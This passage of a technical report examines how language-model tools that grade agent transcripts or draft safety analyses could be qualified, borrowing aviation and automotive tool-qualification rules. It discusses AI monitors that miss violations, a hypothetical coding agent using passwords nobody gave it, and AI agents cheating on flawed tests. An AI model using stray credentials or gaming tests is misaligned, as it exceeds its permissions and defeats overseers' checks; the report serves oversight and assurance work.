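# Qualifying AI tools that produce or review safety evidence

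## Safety evidence, the tools that make it, and the problem of trusting them

Tool qualification is the process of showing that engineers can rely on a software tool for one stated use without checking its output in full. It is established practice in aviation and other industries where failures kill people and where software took over checks that people once did by hand. Language models now do similar work, such as drafting hazard analyses, grading test runs and reviewing safety arguments. Some of their output becomes safety evidence, meaning the test results, analyses and reviews cited to show that a system is safe. In this report, an AI tool is a tool that uses a language model to do this work. The assessed system is the separate system whose safety is in question, and it may well be an AI system too.

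### A safety case in miniature

Safety evidence usually goes into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence to support it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry and healthcare adopted it later, and since 2024 AI developers have taken an interest: Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. (Engineers write similar cases for security and reliability. The umbrella term is assurance case.)

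Suppose a company wants to let an AI coding agent, a model that works through programming tasks by running commands on its own, loose on the company's software. One worry is that the agent will pick up passwords it comes across and use them. The part of the safety case that deals with this worry might look like this:

- Claim: on the company's own software, the agent does not use passwords that nobody gave it.
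- Argument: in 1,000 test runs on the same kind of work, with stray passwords within reach, the agent left them alone. An agent inclined to use them would have done so in some of those runs.
- Evidence: the records of the 1,000 runs, and a verdict on each one (rule kept, or rule broken).

Real safety cases contain many of these fragments. The safety case for an air traffic control system, for example, can run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*).

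The evidence in the example consists of raw records, which a computer wrote while the agent worked, and verdicts based on those records. With 1,000 runs to judge, an AI tool quite likely produced the verdicts. The argument depends on them, but if 30 are wrong, the wording of the claim and the argument stays the same, so nobody reading the safety case can tell.

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on tests of the finished system, whereas an aerospace case would also cite careful decisions made throughout development. If they are right, scoring tools matter more in AI than in other fields, because a case that relies mostly on test results also relies on the tools that scored them.

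### Four jobs for an AI tool

How much damage an undetected error does depends on the job the tool has.

Drafting is the most familiar use of AI tools in safety work. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, cites trials of language models on hazard analysis, HAZOP (a systematic search for ways an industrial process could stray from its design) and failure mode and effects analysis (working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow). An engineer who knows the system may spot a false statement in a draft and remove it. Omissions are worse, because if the draft leaves out a hazard, nobody writes a requirement or designs a test to address it, and the finished safety case still looks complete.

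A tool that runs or scores tests puts its errors directly into the evidence. In the password example, nobody rereads the runs afterwards. The errors may also repeat. If a scorer cannot detect one way of breaking the rule, it will pass every run that breaks the rule that way, so another thousand runs will not reveal the error.

Other tools review the argument. Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases against published criteria, and judged them useful assistants that still need to work alongside human reviewers. Such tools are appealing because people who review very long cases tend to drift into commenting on the presentation rather than the reasoning. Harm requires both that the author make a mistake and that the reviewing tool miss it. But the next reader may check the case less carefully because it has already passed review.

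The remaining job is to search for hazards nobody listed, or for reasons to doubt the argument, which specialists call defeaters. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA survey, found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating parts of an argument into formal notation. A person can check whatever a search finds. A miss leaves the safety case no worse than before, provided nobody counts the empty result as evidence. Once someone writes "a search for further hazards found none" into the case, the case implies something false if the search missed any. Graydon and Lehman ask whether the search for defeaters is meant to add to ordinary safety analysis or replace it, and how much harm a miss does depends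 on the answer.

### The transcript reviewer and its two kinds of error

The scoring tool in the password example is a transcript reviewer, a language model that reads the records (transcripts) of another AI system's test runs and reports whether that system broke a safety rule. It is one kind of AI assessor, an AI tool that gives a verdict. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that a transcript typically contains the task instruction, the agent's running commentary, the commands and other tools it used, and the results they returned. In one exercise, the institute collected 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents attempting hacking puzzles.

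Tools like this are in ordinary use. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with contributors from the British and American government institutes for AI testing, calls them scanners and explains how to build one. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), researchers checked 567 runs of a programming task for cheating by AI agents. One model screened the transcripts, a separate automated analysis covered the code, and another model judged whatever those two had flagged. The researchers had to discard and repeat seven runs. People then read every run the models had labelled as cheating and spot-checked several unflagged runs.

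That division of human labour exposes the reviewer's false alarms much more reliably than its misses. A false alarm is a flag on a run in which the agent kept the rule, and a miss is a pass for a run in which the agent broke it. Reading every run labelled as cheating should expose nearly all the false alarms among those labels, but people will find a miss only if that run is in the spot check. For a safety case the miss is usually the worse error, because it enters the evidence as a clean run, whereas a false alarm takes up somebody's afternoon or, at worst, holds up a safe system. Some designers therefore deliberately make the tool more likely to raise false alarms than to miss violations. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a test of whether coding models exploit flawed tests, instructs its cheating detector to answer "cheating" when unsure, because "it is better to be safe than sorry".

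Two numbers describe how often each error happens, and real ones are available. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for four kinds of flaw in AI tests and compared their verdicts with those of human graders. The flaw closest to the password example is access to information that lets an agent pass without doing the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the reader, the scanner flagged 70% of the transcripts in which people saw a clear violation and passed 84% of the others. Now suppose the coding agent in fact broke the password rule in 100 of its 1,000 runs, and that the company's transcript reviewer performs at those rates:

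| | Agent broke the rule | Agent kept the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the run | 70 | 144 (false alarms) | 214 |
| Reviewer passes the run | 30 (misses) | 756 | 786 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the assessor flags, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of faultless cases that it passes, here 756 out of 900, or 0.84. Both terms come from medical testing. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* explains that the right balance between them depends on the disease and on what the test is for.

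Even with a specificity of 0.84, two thirds of the reviewer's flags in the table are false, because the agent kept the rule far more often than it broke it. Its flags also give a violation rate of 21.4% when the true rate is 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same job with a sensitivity of 0.42 and a specificity of 0.95. On the same 1,000 runs, it would raise 87 flags, close to the true count of 100 violations, but only because false alarms would offset most of the 58 violations it missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the general point that the raw share of a language model's verdicts is a biased estimate, and that correcting it requires both sensitivity and specificity.

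Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts a reviewer must check without flagging any to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. It takes about 75 transcripts with human readers who catch 80% of violations, and about 120 with a scanner that catches half. Even a mediocre reviewer can therefore support a claim that violations are uncommon, given enough transcripts, but only for someone who already knows what share of violations the reviewer catches.

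The figures from Mohl and colleagues are uncertain. The 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.84, and it measures agreement with human graders who, the researchers say, may have missed violations too. The graders could also see the scanner's output while they worked, and a grader who leans towards the scanner's answer will make it look more accurate than it is. Dubois and colleagues advise against showing graders the output where possible.

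### What qualification is, and what it is not

Qualifying a reviewer takes more than measuring its sensitivity. DO-178C is the aviation industry's standard for airborne software. In *AC 20-115D*, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, recognises DO-178C and its companion document on tools, DO-330, as one acceptable way, but not the only one, to meet the agency's software rules. Under DO-178C, tool qualification is the process of obtaining certification credit for a tool within one specific airborne system. Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that the tool's output satisfies an activity the rules require. A tool is therefore qualified for a particular use. In the password example, the question would be whether this company may use this reviewer, with these instructions, to replace people in reading these transcripts.

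Certification is about the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary, defines it as a statement by an independent third party that something meets specified requirements. If an outside body certified the coding agent, it would not thereby have approved every tool the company used along the way. A test result is not a certificate either. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) point out in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a US government primer, that testing produces information about whether a product meets its requirements, and that the formal statement that it does is a separate step.

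Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that an organisation, such as a laboratory, is competent, impartial and consistent at specified kinds of assessment. An accredited laboratory could still choose a poor transcript reviewer, although a good accreditor should ask how it made the choice.

Validation is the concept closest to qualification, but the word has two meanings. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it means confirming with objective evidence that a claim about an intended use is plausible. AI researchers mostly use it more narrowly, to mean running the model on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes, as Mohl and colleagues did. A validation study can be the main evidence for qualifying a tool, but somebody still has to decide whether the error rates are tolerable for the intended use and whether the test cases resembled that use closely enough. When they don't, the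 tool can perform badly. On one set of hacking tasks, the scanners that Mohl and colleagues built flagged almost every transcript, probably because the tasks involved looking for hidden information. A validation may also no longer hold if the model changes, and Dubois and colleagues say that the entire setup then needs to be validated again.

### The central difficulty

The company wants a transcript reviewer because its staff cannot read every transcript, but establishing that the reviewer can be trusted seems to require that same reading. The most important measure is sensitivity, the share of violations the reviewer catches. It cannot be estimated from the flags alone, because the missed violations are all in runs the reviewer passed. Mohl and colleagues say a usable estimate requires about 100 confirmed violations. Finding that many means screening about 1,000 transcripts by hand if one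 run in ten breaks the rule, and about 10,000 if one in a hundred does, so showing that the reviewer would catch violations takes more reading when the agent behaves better. The team reduced the work by having people read a larger share of the flagged transcripts, but still struggled to reach 100. Planting violations supplies cases with known answers, but someone must then show that real violations resemble the planted ones. Human supervision of the tool does not remove the problem either because, as Graydon and Lehman observe, supervising is a different task from doing the work, and nobody yet knows how well people do it. A second language model could check the first, but the company would need a reason to trust that model too.

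## How aviation decides when a tool must be qualified

Aviation faced a version of this problem long before language models. Teams that write flight software use too many tools to prove each one trustworthy, so the industry's rules start with which tools need proof. Section 12.2 of DO-178C gives the criteria for whether a tool needs qualification and how strict the qualification should be. DO-330 then lists what the applicant (the company seeking approval) has to show. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote both documents together. EUROCAE publishes DO-330 as ED-215.

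### The trigger

A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. FAS's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) breaks the rule into steps. (FAS is the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies. Its papers explain the rules but have no official force.)

- If the applicant does not use the tool to show that it has met one of DO-178C's objectives, the tool needs no qualification.
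- If the tool could put an error into the software, it needs none as long as the applicant verifies its output independently of the tool.
- If the tool could only miss an error, the same exemption applies, but the independent check has to confirm the activity that the tool took over.
- Every other tool needs qualification.

The second step can exempt even a tool whose faults could do great damage. For example, a compiler, which translates source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, normally needs no qualification because engineers test the program it produces.

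The third step is harder to satisfy because a checking tool reports only the problems it finds, and confirming that it missed none means repeating the search. The company would have to reread the runs that the transcript reviewer passed, which is the work it adopted the reviewer to avoid.

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that a qualified tool can check the output of an unqualified one, provided the applicant rules out any single error that would affect both. DO-330 also mentions using two dissimilar tools in place of one qualified tool. FAS considered publishing a paper on how to justify this, but Pothon reports that it struggled to reach a consensus and withdrew the proposal. Applicants who want to use two language models instead of a qualified tool therefore have little settled practice to follow.

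### Three criteria and five levels

Once a tool needs qualification, its tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how dangerous the software is. DO-178C has three criteria for what the tool could do wrong.

Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software and could therefore insert an error into it. The standard example is a code generator, which turns design diagrams into source code. Pothon calls it the principal and perhaps the only example.

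Criterion 3 covers tools whose only possible failure is to miss an error, such as a program that checks source code against the company's coding rules. The authority gives certification credit only for the code's compliance with those rules.

Criterion 2 applies when a tool could miss errors but not introduce them, and the applicant uses its output to justify dropping or reducing another verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software. Suppose an analysis tool shows that a program never divides by zero. If the applicant uses the result only to replace an engineer's review of the code for that fault, criterion 3 applies. If the applicant also uses it to justify cancelling some of the tests that would have exposed a division by zero, criterion 2 applies, even though the tool and its output are the same.

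According to Pothon, criterion 2 is treated more strictly because DO-178C relies on several successive verification filters to catch errors. An applicant who claims criterion 2 credit removes a filter, so an error the tool misses has one fewer chance of being caught.

The danger of the software comes from its software level. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft system assigns the level according to the worst effect that a malfunction could have, from catastrophic at level A down to minor at level D. (At level E, where a malfunction has no effect on safety, tool qualification does not apply.) The FAA's circular gives the mapping from criteria and software levels to TQLs, and LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, lays it out as a grid:

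| Software level (worst effect of a malfunction) | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and justifies dropping another activity | Criterion 3: could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

In the right-hand column, a tool that could miss a catastrophic error in the flight controls gets the same scrutiny as one that could miss a minor error. This leniency makes sense only if the other filters are in place.

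### What each end of the scale demands

Most tools are TQL-5, according to FAS, and have to meet 14 objectives. A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76.

The 14 are few enough to go through. They appear in Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a study by two NASA researchers, which the FAA sponsored, of the reasoning behind the aviation standards. Six of them concern the tool in use. The applicant has to:

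- identify the tool, its intended use and the need to qualify it;
- write tool operational requirements, which state what the user needs the tool to do and in what environment;
- show that those requirements are sufficient and correct;
- install the tool in the environment where people will use it;
- show that the installed tool complies with the requirements;
- show that it meets the needs of the software process it serves.

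The last two objectives sound alike, but a tool can meet all its written requirements and still lack something its users need. Pothon explains that the final objective covers users' needs whether or not anyone wrote them down.

Of the other eight objectives, two concern tracking versions and releases, and two concern independent reviews of whether people followed the plans. The remaining four concern dealings with the authority: keeping it informed, agreeing on the method, supplying the evidence, and working out whether any known problem in the tool undermines the requirements.

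None of this concerns how the tool was built. FAS describes TQL-5 as a full black-box approach, and an applicant can qualify a purchased tool without any data from the vendor, although Pothon concedes that analysing known problems may then be difficult. None of the 14 objectives sets a maximum error rate. That matters less for a conventional checker, because its user can write down the exact pattern it must catch. For a transcript reviewer that catches 70% of violations, the applicant would have to decide what share was acceptable and put it into the operational requirements. FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) points out that the applicant also has to cover the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic (broadly, that the same input gives the same output).

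At TQL-4, the applicant can no longer treat the tool entirely as a black box. According to Holloway and Graydon, the applicant adds a second, more detailed set of requirements for the tool, tests that cover them, and formal control over changes and problem reports. TQL-3 also requires evidence about the tool's design and source code, including tests that run every statement. At TQL-2, the tests must make each decision in the code come out both true and false, and someone other than the author must do the checking for 16 objectives.

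At TQL-1, the developer builds the tool almost as if it were flight software. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, which DO-178C otherwise requires only for level A software. Independent checking also extends to 11 more objectives. Pothon estimates that a code generator at this level takes about as much effort as the airborne software itself.

Even then the credit has limits. Qualifying a code generator gives confidence that it translates the design completely and correctly, but the code will still reproduce any errors in the design. Engineers still have to analyse the longest time the code could take to run, which they can do only once the code exists.

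DO-330 also has a rule for tools used to develop or verify another tool, which FAS's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) sets out. If nobody verifies the supporting tool's output, and it could insert an error into the tool it supports, it needs the same TQL as that tool. If it could only miss an error in that tool, TQL-5 is enough. If the supported tool is itself only TQL-5, the supporting tool needs no qualification.

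The rule therefore ends the chain of tool qualification at a tool that its user has tested directly. This is reasonable for a coding-rule checker, because an engineer can work out by hand what the checker should report on each test case. It fits a transcript reviewer badly, because the company could use a second language model to supply the "correct" verdicts for the reviewer's qualification tests, and the rule would not require the company to qualify that model.

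### One use on one project

A tool's qualification holds for only one airborne system, so the applicant states in that system's certification plan that it intends to use the tool. Vendors sell kits of test cases and template documents to reduce the work. LDRA, one of these vendors, tells customers that each project still needs its own qualification and that general approvals from certifiers such as TÜV do not count under DO-330.

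Pothon observes that criteria 2 and 3 differ only in the credit the applicant claims, so nobody can tell which applies by inspecting the tool. The FAA's transition rules illustrate this. The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, put all checking tools in one class. An applicant with a tool from that class may keep its old qualification process if the new rules call for TQL-5, but must requalify the tool if they call for TQL-4, even if the tool's code has not changed.

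Qualification data can still carry over to a new project. Under DO-330, an applicant may reuse a previously qualified tool as it stands if the version, operational requirements, data and environment are all the same and the new project does not need a higher TQL. If only the environment changes, for example because the company replaces its workstations, the user shows that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the new one, and goes back over the operational tests. A change to the tool itself requires an analysis of what needs to be verified again. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European regulator's guidance, includes both a new tool version and a new use of an old tool among the changes to analyse. To apply these rules, the user has to know when the tool has changed.

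Service history, the record of how a tool has performed in use, can support a stronger claim. Pothon describes how this might work. A company qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5 under criterion 3 and keeps all its other checks running. If the records later show that some of those checks never detected an error, the company can propose to drop them and to qualify the tool at TQL-4 under criterion 2, using the original data and the service history as evidence.

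The weakness is that a check may find nothing because it is redundant, because it is poor, or because there was little to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the transcript reviewer passed 786, of which 30 were misses. Suppose a person rereads 20 of the passed runs at random and makes no mistakes. Nearly half the time, that person will find no misses, even though the reviewer misses three in every ten violations. A long service history with no findings can justify dropping a check only if a calculation like this supports it.

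### The argument that DO-330 leaves implicit

DO-330 is a list of objectives. It does not come with an argument that a tool which meets them deserves trust, and Holloway and Graydon set out to write down the argument it implies, as an assurance case. They kept to the standard's wording and refused to guess at reasons that were not there. Simplified, it goes like this:

1. The applicant has correctly worked out which tools need qualification, and at what TQL.
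2. The tool operational requirements capture what the software process needs from the tool.
3. The installed tool complies with those requirements. (From TQL-4 upwards, evidence about how its developer specified, built and tested it supports this too.)
4. Version control, quality assurance and dealings with the authority were good enough for the evidence to be believable.
5. So the tool performs its intended function, with the confidence that its TQL calls for.
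6. So the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it eliminated, reduced or automated.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Everything after it concerns only whether the tool meets its requirements, so if those requirements omit a kind of error, the tool can pass every test and still miss it. Airborne software has some outside protection, because developers must tell the people doing the system safety assessment about any requirements they add. Tools lack this protection. DO-330's own process evaluates added tool requirements against the operational requirements, which may themselves contain the mistake.

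The argument also depends heavily on its first premise, which has little support. In the reconstructed case, the evidence that the applicant correctly identified its qualification needs is a statement in the applicant's plans that it has addressed them. The software level comes from the safety assessment, which is outside DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon warn that if the assessment assigns the wrong level, following the standard is unlikely to have the desired result.

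The step from 5 to 6 is a comparison, but no objective requires anyone to measure how well people did the job before the tool replaced them. This gap may be acceptable in aviation, because a conventional tool that does exactly what its requirements specify will usually do better than a tired engineer at a repetitive task. When a language model reads transcripts, the main dispute is whether it does so as well as human readers.

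In their analysis of DO-178C, which has much the same structure, Holloway and Graydon often found no explanation of why a given set of objectives should be sufficient, so they had to write in a trivial one, that meeting the objectives is enough. The committee that wrote the standard had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but had agreed much less about why, and less still about why an objective applied at one software level and not another. This makes the scheme harder to adapt to AI. If a language model cannot meet an objective such as testing every statement in the source code, the obvious alternative is to offer other evidence that serves the same purpose, but the standard leaves that purpose unclear.

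None of this makes DO-330 unsound. Holloway and Graydon judged the main arguments of DO-178C generally adequate in the abstract, but thought the supporting arguments could be assessed only with the details of a real project. They thought this showed some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of specific products. The scheme is also still being worked out for unfamiliar kinds of tools. Tools that check designs by mathematical proof had so rarely been qualified that NASA paid for a simulated qualification, described in *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*.

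### The transcript reviewer, classified twice

Suppose an aviation authority had to classify the transcript reviewer. In the simplest use, the reviewer reads the records of all 1,000 runs in place of the people the company had planned to use. It could miss a violation, but it cannot insert an error because it cannot change the coding agent. It therefore falls under criterion 3 and is assigned TQL-5, however dangerous the agent might be.

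The company would then write operational requirements covering the password rule, the kinds of transcript the reviewer will read and the share of violations it must catch. The company would test the reviewer on transcripts whose correct verdicts are known, using the exact model and instructions it intends to deploy. It would need nothing from the firm that trained the model. This is quite achievable, leaving aside the determinism problem and the work of finding enough known violations.

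Now suppose the company had also planned a second exercise, in which security staff would place decoy passwords across the live network and an alarm would go off if the agent used one. The reviewer passes every transcript, and a manager cancels the exercise because the agent evidently leaves passwords alone. The manager has used the reviewer's verdicts to justify dropping a separate verification activity, so the reviewer falls under criterion 2. For level A or B software, that would mean TQL-4, with requirements describing every function of the tool and more detail about its architecture. A company that rents a language model over the internet cannot write those requirements or provide that detail.

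Pothon writes that applicants in this position can fall back on qualifying the tool at TQL-5 and claiming credit only for the data it checked. In the example, the reviewer may then replace the human readers, but the decoy exercise still goes ahead.

(There is a third possibility. If the company trained the agent to earn good verdicts from the reviewer, the reviewer's mistakes could shape the agent's behaviour. The verdicts would not literally be part of the agent, as criterion 1 requires, but the reviewer would be able to introduce a fault and not merely overlook one.)

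The first classification is correct by the table but too generous. TQL-5 is tolerable for a checking tool in aviation because other reviews and tests may still catch an error that the tool misses. In the password example without the decoy exercise, a violation that the reviewer misses enters the safety case as a clean run. The company has the same evidence whether it cancels the exercise or never plans one, yet only cancelling it triggers criterion 2. Aviation has some protection against this loophole because DO-178C fixes in advance the objectives that an applicant must meet. The applicant may propose its own activities for meeting them, subject to the authority's approval, but an objective without evidence is a visible gap. AI developers have no comparable list of objectives.

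### No software levels for AI

RTCA and EUROCAE intended DO-330 to be usable in other industries, but it does not work on its own. Pothon says an industry must first supply a standard that makes DO-330 applicable, its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification, and its own method for getting from those criteria to a TQL. The car, industrial and rail sectors have their own tool schemes. AI safety could borrow aviation's three criteria with little change, as the transcript reviewer example shows, but it has no agreed entries for the left-hand column of the table.

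Without that column, no one can say whether a criterion 2 reviewer needs TQL-4 or TQL-5. Treating everything as level A, as a cautious company might, would not help it decide where to spend effort. Holloway and Graydon point out that assigning too high a level wastes resources and assigning too low a level lets errors through.

A scale for AI would be awkward to construct because the harm an agent can do depends on where it is used, a problem aviation mostly avoids. Flight software has a fixed function, so safety assessors can consider what happens to the aircraft if that function fails. The worst thing a coding agent can do with a stolen password depends on what the password opens. The same agent might deserve level D on a company's lunch-menu website and level A on the software that controls a power station. Each deployment would therefore need its own level, and someone, preferably outside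 the team that wants to use the tool, would have to revisit that level whenever the agent gained access to something new. Holloway and Graydon wonder whether even aviation can keep safety assessment separate from software development as software takes over more functions and becomes more entangled with the rest of the aircraft.

As the software level rises from D to A, DO-178C requires more thorough testing and more independent review of the airborne software. These extra checks are why the criterion 3 column can stay at TQL-5 at every level. An AI developer who copied that column without the rest of the standard would be applying aviation's least strict tool qualification level to their most dangerous systems, without the checks that make it acceptable.

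## Tool rules in other industries and the first rules for AI tools

The car industry grades tools under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, by judging whether an error in the tool could matter and whether anyone would notice it. Because the method starts with these judgements rather than with how dangerous the system is, AI developers could use most of it without first agreeing on a scale of danger. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard that ISO 26262 adapts, also takes account of later checks. Both standards predate language models. Rules written for AI tools have only recently begun to appear, mostly as drafts.

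### How ISO 26262 grades a tool

Engineers go through the method separately for each use of each tool.

They begin with tool impact (TI), which is whether a malfunctioning tool could put an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one. The chip maker Analog Devices describes the two grades in its guide, *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*. TI1 applies if the engineers can argue that the tool could do neither, and TI2, the stricter grade, applies in all other cases.

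The engineers then rate tool error detection (TD), which is how confident they are that something in their process would prevent the malfunction or catch the wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.

The two grades together give a tool confidence level (TCL). Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, a guide from a tool qualification company, lists the combinations:

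| | TD1: errors very likely caught | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCLs are numbered in the opposite order to aviation's tool levels. TQL-1 is the strictest level in DO-330, whereas a TCL1 tool needs no qualification. The TCL describes how much confidence the company has in the tool before any qualification. Siemens summarises this confidence as high at TCL1, medium at TCL2 and low at TCL3.

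For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four ways to gain the missing confidence:

- Use history: the company shows that people have already used the tool for the same purpose in comparable conditions, and that someone systematically recorded its malfunctions.
- Assessment of the tool's development: the company examines how the developer built the tool and compares that with a recognised development process.
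- Validation: the company tests the tool against its requirements and studies how it behaves when something goes wrong.
- Development to a safety standard: the developer builds the tool with the same kind of discipline as safety-related software.

The danger of the car's function matters only at this point. ISO 26262 rates that danger by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. At ASIL D, it recommends validation and development to a safety standard more strongly than the other two methods.

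### The method applied at BMW

Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, went through this process for a checking tool. BMW's automated driving system has two channels that can each drive the car, and logic that decides which one takes over after a failure. The team checked that logic with NuSMV, a free model checker, which searches the states a model can reach for any that break a stated rule. They ran it on 48 single failures and 2,256 double failures and found one case that the specification did not cover, in which the timing of a communication link's recovery caused two operating modes to become active at once.

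To qualify the tool, the team first worked out which of its errors were critical to safety. Only missed faults were, and the team thought the most likely causes were that the check had not run or had applied the wrong specification. They chose to validate the tool by planting faults in the model's components, in the connections between them and in the table of failure combinations, to show that the tool would report them. They also restricted who could use the tool, to reduce the risk of misuse.

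A company could test the transcript reviewer in the same way, by planting password violations in transcripts. But Schmid and colleagues argued that a subset of test cases was enough because they wanted to show that the tool was accurate, not cover every case. That is reasonable for a model checker, which applies the same procedure to every state, so catching one fault is a good reason to expect that it will catch others of the same form. If a reviewer catches 70 violations in 100, the company can't assume that catching one means it will catch others like it, so it would need to plant enough violations to estimate how often the reviewer misses one.

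### Credit for checks that come later

DO-178C treats verification of a tool's output as either done or not done, while ISO 26262 also gives partial credit, since medium confidence in later checks lowers a tool from TCL3 to TCL2. The checks need not be designed for the tool. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that a tool reaches TCL1 if the user's existing processes are highly likely to detect all its potential errors, so a road test planned for other reasons can count if it would expose them.

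The transcript reviewer is a TI2 tool, because a miss could hide a violation. Its confidence level then depends on what else the company does:

- If independent staff reread all 1,000 transcripts, the company can argue for TD1. The reviewer is at TCL1 and needs no qualification.
- If nobody rereads them but the decoy passwords go out on the live network, TD2 is arguable. The decoys should expose an agent that often uses stray passwords, but they might miss one that rarely does. The reviewer is at TCL2.
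- If the company does neither, the reviewer is at TD3 and TCL3.

Under aviation's criteria, a company that cancels the decoy exercise raises its tool's level, but a company that never planned the exercise does not. ISO 26262 closes this loophole by treating the two companies alike, because TD depends only on the checks a company performs. ISO 26262 is also stricter about a checking tool when no later check would catch what it misses. Under aviation's criterion 3, such a tool stays at TQL-5 however dangerous the software is, whereas ISO 26262 puts it at TCL3, the same level as a code generator whose output nobody tests.

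The weakness is that "high" and "medium" have no numbers attached. Suppose the reviewer missed violations in 30 of the 786 runs it passed, and staff reread a random tenth of the 786 without making mistakes. They have about a 96% chance of finding at least one miss, but about 27 of the 30 will still be in the evidence as clean runs. According to Analog Devices, the grade concerns both the malfunction and the erroneous output it causes. The spot check will probably reveal the malfunction but leave most of the erroneous outputs undetected, so it cannot justify TD1 unless the company rereads the remaining runs when the check finds a miss.

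IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes by what they do. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that could end up in the program that runs the safety system. T2 tools test or check the design or the program, so they could miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program. The transcript reviewer most resembles a T2 tool.

Users of T2 and T3 tools have to assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail, then guard against the failures they identify. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or manual. If that evidence is missing, users can instead apply effective measures to control the faults that the tool might cause in the finished system. IEC 61508 therefore also allows downstream safeguards to count, although it has no equivalent of the TD grades.

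### AI in the product and AI as a tool

Most of the new rules on AI concern AI that becomes part of a product, such as a system that detects pedestrians. An AI tool that reviews transcripts does not become part of a product, and this affects which rules apply to it. Standards committees recognise the difference. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, separates three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions.

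ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with the same title, is in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, a page on Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes the third case as the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. The added word "verify" matters here because a tool that judges test records is helping to verify.

Four other documents are mainly about AI in products:

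- ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) came out in December 2024 as a publicly available specification. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function or serves as a safety mechanism.
- ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation, which EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are writing together. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a June 2026 workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date.
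- NPA 2025-07, a set of specifications on AI trustworthiness that EASA proposed on 10 November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.
- Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, which came out on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. It extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. EASA's announcement does not mention development tools.

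Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in the frameworks and software that developers use to build AI models. These tools need not contain AI themselves, and a program that trains a neural network is usually conventional software. One part of the clause covers tools that support the "AI-safety lifecycle", a heading broad enough to include a language model that reviews tests of a car's AI. But hazard analysis is outside the document's scope, so it offers little to a company whose AI tool drafts hazard analyses.

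Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the rulemaking and Issue 03.

### What regulators and drafts require of AI tools

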